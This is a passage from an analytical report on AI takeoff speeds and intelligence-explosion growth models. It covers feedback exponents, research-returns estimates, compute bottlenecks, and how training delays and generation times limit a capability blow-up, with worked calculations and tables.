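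Growth can still become very fast after a slow start. Christiano described AI as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". By slow takeoff he meant that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The pure quadratic-growth model meets this definition. In that model, each doubling takes half the time left until output becomes infinite, so a four-year doubling starts eight years before that point and ends four years before it. The first one-year doubling starts two years before it. By this report's calculation, any growth exponent up to 3 also meets the definition. A person can therefore agree with Christiano about slow takeoff and still expect a growth curve that goes to infinity at a finite date.

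But gradual automation does not guarantee that the test will be passed. When Erdil let the feedback exponent rise over time in his simulations for Metaculus, some runs produced a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense and others a fast one.

The opposing view, which Martin associates with Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that AI contributes little to its own improvement until it crosses a threshold, perhaps because of a few key insights, and then contributes a great deal. Fermi's uranium pile behaved this way, and on a common reading human evolution did too, since chimpanzees are our close relatives but have no science. If weaker AI systems are like chimpanzees in this respect, they will be of little use for research until shortly before AI becomes extremely powerful.

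Christiano considered the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so the large jump in that ability from chimpanzees to humans is little evidence about a technology that engineers are trying to make useful at every stage. He thought technology had usually improved gradually, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his later debate with Yudkowsky.

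In terms of the model, the two sides disagree about how large x will be when the feedback first becomes noticeable. Christiano's view predicts small speed-ups well in advance, so their absence would be evidence against his view but not against the threshold view. Seeing small speed-ups would favour his view somewhat, but it would not rule out a later threshold.

Continuous growth can also feel like a jump to those who fall behind. Martin pointed out that if the curve is steep enough, a project with a lead of a few months can pull far ahead of the rest of the world without any discontinuity. Suppose two projects follow the mixed equation independently, three months apart. The leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rival at the start of the example and 2.8 times as capable at year 6.5 (calculated for this text).

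### Whether anything could count against it

Critics can object that no evidence could count against the claim of a hidden acceleration, because its proponents can treat faster progress as confirmation and slow progress as the early part of the curve. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar objection to a different claim, the one in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complained that the book lacks the evidence needed to support its title.

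The objection is right about a vague version of the growth claim, because whenever steady progress refutes one value of x₀, a proponent can retreat to a smaller one. In the example, the mixed equation predicts that capability will be 46 times its starting level at year five. If it had risen only 32-fold, as plain exponential growth predicts, that measurement would be about a thousand times less likely under the mixed equation than under the exponential, given a 10 per cent error and a known g. But lowering x₀ to 0.1 per cent would change the mixed equation's prediction to 33 times and move the blow-up to year ten. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove for their own model that no test on a record of fixed length can exclude an acceleration that may be arbitrarily small. Those early years are no better a test of the claim that growth will stay exponential,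 since the two predictions coincide.

Each retreat postpones the predicted blow-up. If someone first forecast a blow-up in seven years and now needs ten, the original forecast failed. Proponents who give values for g and x₀ in advance commit themselves to a whole curve, so a steady record at year five would count heavily against them even though their predicted blow-up was still 20 months away.

A more direct test is to measure x itself. According to the equation, AI's speed-up of research doubles whenever capability doubles. In the example, it rises from 1 per cent to nearly 9 per cent in three years. If controlled comparisons of research with and without AI showed a speed-up still close to 1 per cent after capability had risen eightfold, the equation would be wrong, whatever the overall trend looked like. The experiment would have to be fairly precise. It would also have to measure the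 effect on progress as a whole, because a tool that halves the time needed to write code may do little for research that is limited by computing power.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes more fully what researchers would have to measure. Its model compares how much an AI improvement raises research productivity with how quickly further improvements get harder. It counts only gains that survive testing, training and deployment into the next system. If the gain is larger than the hardening, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is smaller, the effect dies away. Mixed growth with constant g and k has no hardening, so in Burtsev's terms its feedback amplifies from the first day, long before anyone could see it in the trend.

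A system can cross Burtsev's threshold while its growth still looks ordinary, and more money or computing power can produce rapid growth in a system that never crosses it. Burtsev therefore concludes that capability growth alone cannot show whether a system has crossed the threshold. A better sign is whether successive gains in AI research ability become more effective at producing further gains. Evidence that they are becoming less effective would count against a coming explosion, even during rapid growth.

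A speed-up alone does not confirm an explosion. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the feedback always stays below the threshold for an explosion, yet AGI arrives 2.7 years earlier than without feedback (after 21.4 years instead of 24) and superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier. Burtsev chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour and had no direct estimates of the feedback.

The essay *Lossy self-improvement* offers a rival hypothesis, that AI models will become central to AI development but with so much friction, loss and repetition that the trend looks closer to linear than exponential. Early on, this hypothesis and the mixed equation fit the same measurements, but their predictions differ once AI does most of the research. The mixed equation requires growth to more than double once AI causes most of the progress. If overall progress instead continued at about the old pace,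 with human effort and computing power growing much as before, that would be strong evidence against the equation.

The claim that progress will jump at a sudden threshold is harder to test, because growth before the threshold is not evidence for or against it. To make the claim testable, its proponents have to say in advance which ability marks the threshold, such as running a research project from start to finish without human help. If AI acquired that ability and progress did not jump, that version of the claim would be wrong. Two economists writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, note that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, which has caused a lot of confusion. If the term covers any use of AI in AI research, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and its presence does not imply that progress will accelerate. If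 it means that AI designs its successors without people, progress could be steady for years before anyone can test the claim.

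## Estimating how strongly capability feeds back

The formula p = 1 + λ − β comes from Charles Jones's equation for how research effort turns into progress. Researchers have estimated the equation's parameters from past records, but some estimates imply acceleration and others imply slowdown.

### Deriving the exponent

Applied to AI software, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the time scale.

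As before, λ stands for the returns to adding researchers and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing the equation by A:

g = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

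Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. With computing power C, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = kA^(1+λ−β), with k = δC^λ

So p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if each improvement speeds up research more than it slows it down by using up an easy idea.

Under Jones's usual limit of λ ≤ 1, the quadratic-growth model is therefore the extreme case in which ideas do not get any harder to find.

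The limit on λ makes sense when L is a head count, but less so when the researchers themselves improve. Suppose better software makes each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run, so that effective labour grows as A² instead of A. If the true λ is 0.7, the speed of research then rises as A^1.4. An economist who counted only copies would estimate λ at 1.4. Large teams can also specialise, which pushes λ up.

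The letter r is easy to misread in this literature because Ord uses it for the growth exponent, whereas Li and colleagues use it for the returns ratio, λ/β. In Ord's notation, r = 2 is the quadratic-growth model. In Li and colleagues' notation, r = 2 means only that λ is twice β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the growth exponent is 1.5.

The returns ratio is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, so it determines whether the model has a blow-up. The date of any blow-up depends on the difference between λ and β. The table, calculated for this report, assumes that software is improving by 10 per cent a year when AI takes over the research.

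| λ | β | Returns ratio λ/β | Growth exponent p | Years to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 2 | 10 |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 26 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

The two rows with a returns ratio of 1.39 have very different dates. In one of them, the ratio equals the exponent only because β is close to 1.

### Reading the ratio from past growth

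Jones's equation offers a shortcut to the returns ratio. Suppose that software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers has also grown steadily. The growth rate g can stay constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, and this requires

returns ratio = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

If efficiency doubles every six months and the research workforce doubles every twelve, the ratio is 2. The method can't separate λ from β, so it can show whether to expect a blow-up but not when.

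Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects records of how much computing power AI programs needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, the computing power needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For the board game Go, efficiency doubled every four months.

The report gives most weight to language models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that their training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. From November 2021, the price of running a model of given performance halved about every 3.6 months. The first figure leaves out improvements that developers make after training, and the second partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chose a figure roughly midway between them, six months, as the doubling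 time for both training and running efficiency. Using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, it concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which means a returns ratio above 1.

These records measure efficiency at tasks that AI could already do. They don't capture improvements such as the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which made the same model much better at conversation. Forethought suspects that such new capabilities have contributed more to progress than efficiency gains have. If so, estimates based on these records may understate the feedback.

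A bigger problem is that researchers had more computing power every year as well as more colleagues. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how much the estimate depends on whether progress is attributed to labour or computing power. According to a summary posted under the essay, their annual growth rates for an AI laboratory are about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for research computing power.

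If labour accounts for all research effort, the returns ratio is 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3, which is above 1, so automated research accelerates. If computing power instead accounts for two-thirds of the effort and labour for one-third, total effort grew at 1.15 a year and the ratio is 0.96. If AI then multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, only labour's third counts, and the ratio drops to about 0.32. (These ratios are calculated for this text from the figures in the summary, which also reports a roughly threefold cut to below 1.) The same record is therefore consistent with either a runaway loop or one with about a third of the strength needed for acceleration.

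Measurement error alone can also change the answer. Epoch's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time of training efficiency runs from 5 to 14 months. Combined with labour growth of 0.85 a year, that gives returns ratios from 2.0 down to 0.7, even if all the efficiency gains are attributed to labour.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace these indirect inferences. A laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their progress. Other tests would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms, or check whether an improvement found on small models carries over to large ones.

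Counting AI labour is no easier than counting human labour. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Li and colleagues point out that this figure measures activity, not effective research labour. An agent can run all day on an experiment that a good researcher would skip.

### Two estimates from late 2026

In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors published a working paper titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) summarises the paper on its website under the same title. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and the paper argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These automated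 researchers would then help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again.

The paper's central estimates, as quoted by Li and colleagues, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make the returns ratio and the growth exponent both about 1.39. That exponent is well below the 2 of quadratic growth, but any exponent above 1 is enough for modeled capability to reach infinity in finite time.

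*Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports a forecast that, if nothing holds the process back, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year's worth of research would then take about five weeks.

The equation gives a similar figure. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up, so it has risen tenfold when 90 per cent of the time from the start to the blow-up has passed. With p = 1.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, which Li and colleagues use as an illustration, the blow-up comes after 16.7 months. After 15 months, the growth rate is ten times its starting value and software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start (calculated for this text).

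Knowing λ and β exactly would not be enough to predict the precise date of the blow-up, because discoveries arrive at random. Li and colleagues calculate that if each discovery improves software by 1 per cent, the randomness averages out, and the blow-up comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months with 90 per cent probability. If progress depends on rare discoveries that each double efficiency, the range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

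The central values also leave out shortages of computing power and data, which the working paper treats as separate frictions. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, an article in a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that the authors describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the feedback into two parts. Higher capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks, while higher efficiency gets more research out of each chip on the tasks AI already performs. In the paper's model, an explosion with fixed computing power and human labour requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid gains in one can't make up for slow gains in the other.

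Suppose that a project consists of tasks done one after another and that AI can do 90 per cent of the work. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take a tenth of the original time, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. If AI can instead do every task but never becomes cheaper to run, the laboratory has a large workforce of fixed size, and the feedback loop stops.

Tadepalli calibrated both parts with data on recent progress. Capability was probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but efficiency was so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. When he drew the parameters at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined.

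### Fast progress below the threshold

A returns ratio below 1 rules out a blow-up but still allows rapid growth. Forethought therefore separates two effects of automation. When AI first takes over the research, the number of researchers jumps and progress speeds up at once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns ratio.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, a ratio of 0.5, and that automation multiplies research labour by a thousand. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32. It then falls as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old level once software is a thousand times as efficient. If efficiency was doubling every six months before automation, this thousandfold gain takes 1.4 years instead of five (calculated for this text). The feedback is too weak for an explosion, but that would be hard to believe during those 17 months.

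Computing power is also unlikely to stay fixed. The total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI figure in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If the stock keeps growing at a constant rate, a loop below the threshold settles into exponential growth. Solving Jones's equation for this case gives

growth rate of software = growth rate of chips × ratio / (1 − ratio)

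With a returns ratio of 0.5, software eventually improves as fast as the chip stock grows, doubling every seven months. With a ratio of 0.8, it improves four times as fast, doubling in under two months, still without a blow-up.

### Feedback between industries

The loop discussed so far runs only through AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector also makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better AI can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI.

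Their model contains two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in each sector aid research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns.

Sectors that could not explode alone can therefore do so together. Suppose that each doubling of AI software supports another 0.6 of a doubling in software and 0.5 of a doubling in chip design, and that each doubling in chip design does the same in reverse. Software alone would run down, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both fields double, each receives enough support for another 1.1 doublings, and growth accelerates. (These numbers are invented for this text.)

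Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of research automated in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as further tasks were automated fast enough. The six-year figure depends on software research being fully automated, so it is not a forecast of when an explosion would happen.

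When p is close to 1, the blow-up date is very sensitive to it, so passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a quick blow-up. If software efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over, the blow-up is under two years away with p = 1.39 but 36 years away with p = 1.02. These estimates ignore the time needed to train each new model, which Ord shows must shrink rapidly towards zero for a blow-up to occur.

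The slow cases make averages misleading. Suppose a forecaster is sure of an explosion and considers every value of p between 1 and 1.5 equally likely. At the same starting growth rate, the median time to the blow-up is 2.9 years, but there is a 14 per cent chance that it takes more than ten years and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than thirty (calculated for this text). The average time is infinite because values of p very close to 1 give extremely long waiting times. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the forecaster's probabilities do not fall to zero as p approaches 1.

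### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If a laboratory suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of them might have nothing to run. A co-author of the Forethought report treats this as the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

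How much a fixed supply of computing power limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table, calculated for this report, shows how total research effort changes when labour grows a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. Both inputs have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity σ | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|
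| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and the growth exponent falls towards 1 − β. At σ = 0.5, for example, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort. When σ is above 1, labour can substitute for chips, and the exponent rises towards its full value of 1 + λ − β.

The estimate that Ho and Whitfill cut to a third assumes the middle case, σ = 1. If computing power's share of research effort is α, the exponent p becomes 1 + (1 − α)λ − β. With the working paper's λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, a share of two-thirds lowers p from 1.39 to 0.46. The blow-up would still occur only if the share were below 28 per cent.

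In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly, using data on research computing power and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model. In the first, labour could readily replace computing power. The second accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it the two inputs were strong complements, so extra labour was of little use without more chips.

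The disagreement between the two versions is about what kind of experiment researchers need. If they can learn what they want from a small model, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Forethought makes this reply to the objection, noting that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

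The reply is strong if its premise holds. Suppose that the number of experiments a laboratory can run on its existing chips rises in proportion to A, as the number of AI researchers does. Total effort then also rises in proportion to A, whatever the elasticity, so the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β and the bottleneck disappears.

The premise fails if an idea can be trusted only after a test at the scale of the largest current models. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to train more capable models, so each generation of frontier experiments can still use up all the chips. Historical data from four companies cannot settle which case will apply when AI labour is a thousand times as plentiful, because the companies have never operated near that ratio of labour to chips.

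In an online comment, Whitfill said he had updated his view and now accepted a more general form of the reply. He agreed that whether inputs are complements or substitutes matters only if some of them can grow explosively and others can't. If the returns to research are high enough in every sector, including the one that supplies experiments, an explosion follows in either case.

Chips are only one possible bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) models AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. The model applies to cancer drug research as well as software, and a field with slow physical trials will gain less from the same AI.

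This kind of bottleneck can also shrink as AI takes over more of the work. In the example of tasks done one after another, the maximum speed-up is 10 times when AI does 90 per cent of the work, 20 times at 95 per cent and 40 times at 97.5 per cent. Progress can therefore keep accelerating if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, the condition Davidson and colleagues attach to their result. Tasks that AI can never do would put a fixed limit on the speed-up.

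### Diminishing returns and wasted effort

Some critics doubt that the returns are high enough even before any bottleneck appears. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the returns ratio, his estimate puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than any figure above. He expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, but no sudden explosion soon. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

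METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic is a partial reply. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that part. A twofold speed-up is also compatible with Naam's view, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research.

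In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam disputes the assumption that a million AI researchers would achieve much more than a thousand. He argues that running more agents in parallel helps them solve many problems faster but adds much less to their ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, gains on harder problems often shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. If the gains stopped, λ would be close to zero at that scale, and p would fall below 1.

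This is good evidence against treating a large number of copies as a superior intellect. It is weaker evidence about the whole loop, in which later generations consist of better models and not just more copies of today's. Naam's experiments are also less relevant if most progress in AI research comes from thousands of modest improvements that agents can pursue separately, because speed on many problems then matters most. They are more relevant if progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs. Naam leaves open whether groups of agents could produce such breakthroughs, calling this the harder question.

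The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction and repetition will hold back AI self-improvement. If half of all AI labour is always wasted, k is smaller and the blow-up comes later, but the exponent p is unchanged. p falls if the wasted share rises with capability, for example because larger groups of agents are harder to coordinate.

Li and colleagues calculate how fast the useful share of AI labour would have to shrink to prevent the blow-up. Their calculation concerns labour that developers divert to other purposes, but the same algebra applies to wasted labour. With the working paper's central values, the blow-up disappears if the share of AI labour doing useful capability research falls at least as fast as A^(−0.28). At that rate, the share would fall to about 15 per cent of its starting value by the time software is a thousand times as efficient.

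## Checking for delays and ceilings

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately and that capability can rise forever. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers find better methods, then must train a new model with them and put it to work before it can help with the next round. Capability presumably also has a limit.

### Improvements that arrive in rounds

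Suppose that AI capability starts at 0.1 and improves once a year, by its own square:

new A = A + A²

The first round adds 10 per cent. The corresponding continuous equation, with k = 1, reaches infinity after ten years. The table, calculated for this text, compares the round-by-round version with the continuous one, and includes a version with half-year rounds that each add half of A².

| Years | Continuous | One-year rounds | Half-year rounds |
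|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 12 | – | 1.97 | 19 |
| 13 | – | 5.83 | 22,000 |
| 14 | – | 40 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

With one-year rounds, capability is only 0.61 when the continuous model reaches infinity. Four rounds later it is about 40. The steep rise still happens, but a few years later, and capability never becomes infinite.

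The reciprocal 1/A shows why. In the continuous model, it starts at 10 and falls by 1 every year until it reaches zero. In the version with rounds, it falls by 1/(1 + A), which is 0.91 in the first year, 0.70 in the tenth and 0.15 in the fourteenth. If 1/A is the number of chips needed to run one AI researcher, each new model reduces that number, but none brings it to zero.

Once A is well above 1, the squared term dominates and each round roughly squares capability. Capability goes from 40 to 1,625 and then to 2.6 million. This is double-exponential growth, in which the number of digits roughly doubles every round.

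The two models stay close as long as each round adds only a few per cent. They separate when the time left in the continuous model, 1/g, falls to a few rounds. AI software may already be at that point. If efficiency doubles every six months, 1/g is under nine months. In 2025, Forethought estimated the gap between frontier models at one to two years. With p = 2, the continuous equation would then predict infinite capability before the next model came out. Smaller improvements to existing models can feed back sooner, so the relevant round may be shorter, but the formula for the time left is unreliable at such growth rates.

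### Ord's two conditions

Each cycle of a feedback loop takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back to the microphone. A continuous model works well for steps this short, but in AI research each step can last months or years.

Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He lets it change from one step to the next and proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold.

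One requirement, the "Zeno condition", is that the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If they don't, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains are.

The other is the "boundlessness condition", which requires capability to eventually pass every finite level if the rounds go on forever. Gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on fail this test because they never add up to more than 1, even if infinitely many rounds happen in one afternoon.

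The boundlessness condition is easy to meet. A gain of 1 per round is enough, and so are shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because their sum grows without limit. The Zeno condition is much harder to meet, because generation times have to approach zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. If rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, starting at one year, the whole series finishes within two years.

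Ord uses two examples to show that greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for narrowly missing the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, which shrinks only slightly faster, and adds just 1/n to capability. Capability then becomes infinite after about 100 units of time, by this report's calculation.

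So an infinite result depends on rounds getting ever shorter and hardly at all on gains getting ever larger. The continuous equation doesn't show this because it has no rounds. Ord compares the difference to compound interest. Compounding more often always increases growth, but it matters far more when growth is faster than exponential, and a blow-up requires infinitely many compoundings before a fixed date.

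Any minimum generation time, however short, therefore rules out a blow-up. If every round takes at least a day, capability can grow no faster than it would with a constant generation time of one day, and that growth is finite on every date. Growth can still be super-exponential, as it is in the table. Ord regards super-exponential growth without a blow-up as the default once a model includes rounds, though it cannot occur in the continuous equation dA/dt = kA^p.

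Falling doubling times are therefore weaker evidence for a blow-up than they seem. When every round takes one year, the doubling time implied by each year's growth falls from 3.0 years in year eight to 1.0 in year twelve, dropping by almost exactly half a year each year (calculated for this text). Extending that line would put the doubling time at zero, and capability at infinity, in year fourteen. The actual doubling time in year fourteen is 0.36 years, and from then on it roughly halves each year without reaching zero.

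### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that does meet both conditions. It works like Yudkowsky's later example of engineers who run on the computers they improve, so each doubling in speed halves the time needed for the next. In Ord's retelling, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

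Each round here only doubles speed, which would be ordinary exponential growth if the rounds had a fixed length. The one-year rounds in the table above have the opposite combination, fixed length and growing gains, and speed never reaches infinity.

A blow-up doesn't require speed to double with each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how fast the machines have to improve. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Their total grows without limit, so there is no blow-up. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, and the whole series takes about 1.64 times as long as the first round.

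Ord considers the example instructive but impractical. Chip research is getting more expensive, computing has physical limits, and a factory needs time to produce a new generation of chips no matter how quickly someone designs it.

A minimum round length prevents computer speed from becoming infinite, but growth in the fifth year would still be so fast that people living through it would hardly notice the difference. Suppose that Solomonoff's rounds shrink as he described but can't take less than a month. Computers reach 32 times their original speed after just under four years, then double every month. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, they are at 64 times their original speed. A year later, they are at 262,000 times their original speed. (These figures are calculated for this text.)

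### Whether training runs can keep getting shorter

For AI software, the best-known candidate for a minimum delay is the training run, in which a developer produces a new model by running a learning algorithm in large data centres. In 2025, training runs for the most advanced models took about three months.

In their Forethought report on automating AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this objection seriously but thought that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They argued that developers choose how long a training run lasts by weighing the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing power, and would choose shorter runs if models went out of date within weeks.

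Better algorithms would make those shorter runs possible. Suppose a run takes two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer can use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson concluded that if each run can be somewhat faster than the last, the length of a run could eventually approach zero. If every generation repeated the threefold cut, all the runs together would take three months (calculated for this text).

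Runs that each finish somewhat faster than the last can still fail the Zeno condition. For example, runs of 2 months, 1 month, ⅔ of a month, ½ a month and so on fail it, even though their lengths approach zero.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. By its central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Developers who must also retrain their models need a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

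Retraining slows the quadratic-growth model more. The model's growth rate doubles with every doubling of capability, so requiring a second doubling for training halves how quickly the process accelerates. Retraining lowers the growth exponent p from 2 to 1.5, and the time left at a given growth rate doubles from 1/g to 2/g (calculated for this text). For the central estimate, p drops only from 1.20 to 1.17.

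This reasoning assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI gradually sped up research. The same note models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while a training run still lasts 100 days. With one set of parameters, software goes to infinity after about 5 months if developers can apply improvements instantly and after about 16 months if they have to retrain. If the first run lasts 30 days, the retraining case takes about 10 months. The note concludes that an explosion in less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs shorten beforehand or developers find large improvements that need no retraining.

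Both calculations assume that retraining can speed up without limit, but Ord rejects this assumption. He expects the time needed to design and train a new generation to reach a fixed minimum. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so gains from rewriting it should run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to develop and test, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

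Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop progress eventually, and they don't claim that training runs can shrink forever. They also admit that every approach without long training runs might fail. Neither they nor Ord estimate how short training runs can get, though Ord gives examples. If each generation were ten times as capable as the last, a minimum of three months per generation would allow a ten-thousandfold rise in a year, and a minimum of one week would allow the same rise in a month. Neither is a blow-up, but a government or laboratory would have far less time to react in the second case.

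### A fixed delay

A delay has a similar effect in models where progress is continuous. Li and colleagues assume that an improvement takes a time D to reach the AI systems that do the research. The amount of research labour then depends on capability as it was D ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on capability now:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ

They prove that capability stays finite on every date for any delay D above zero, however high the returns to research are. The proof works through one delay at a time. If D is three months, the labour available over the next three months depends only on what has already happened, so it is finite and produces a finite amount of progress. The same reasoning applies to every three-month period after that.

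They also work out how fast capability grows in the long run. Writing B for A^β turns the equation into

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant and r is the returns ratio λ/β. Over each delay, B therefore rises to roughly the power r of its earlier value, which multiplies its logarithm by r. With a delay of three months and a returns ratio of 1.386, the value implied by Chan and his co-authors' central estimates, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months.

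A system with a million times its starting capability would have a trillion times that starting capability about 6.4 months later, and 10²⁴ times after another 6.4 months. The doubling period is proportional to the delay, so cutting the delay to one month would shorten the doubling period to 2.1 months.

Early progress looks very different from this eventual pattern. The table is for a case where software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research. The delayed figures are this report's own calculations, made by solving the equation step by step.

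| Months | No feedback (doubling every 4.5 months) | Feedback without delay | Feedback with three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16.7 | 13 | infinite | 10 |
| 21 | 25 | – | 25 |
| 24 | 40 | – | 52 |
| 30 | 102 | – | 330 |
| 36 | 256 | – | 4,800 |

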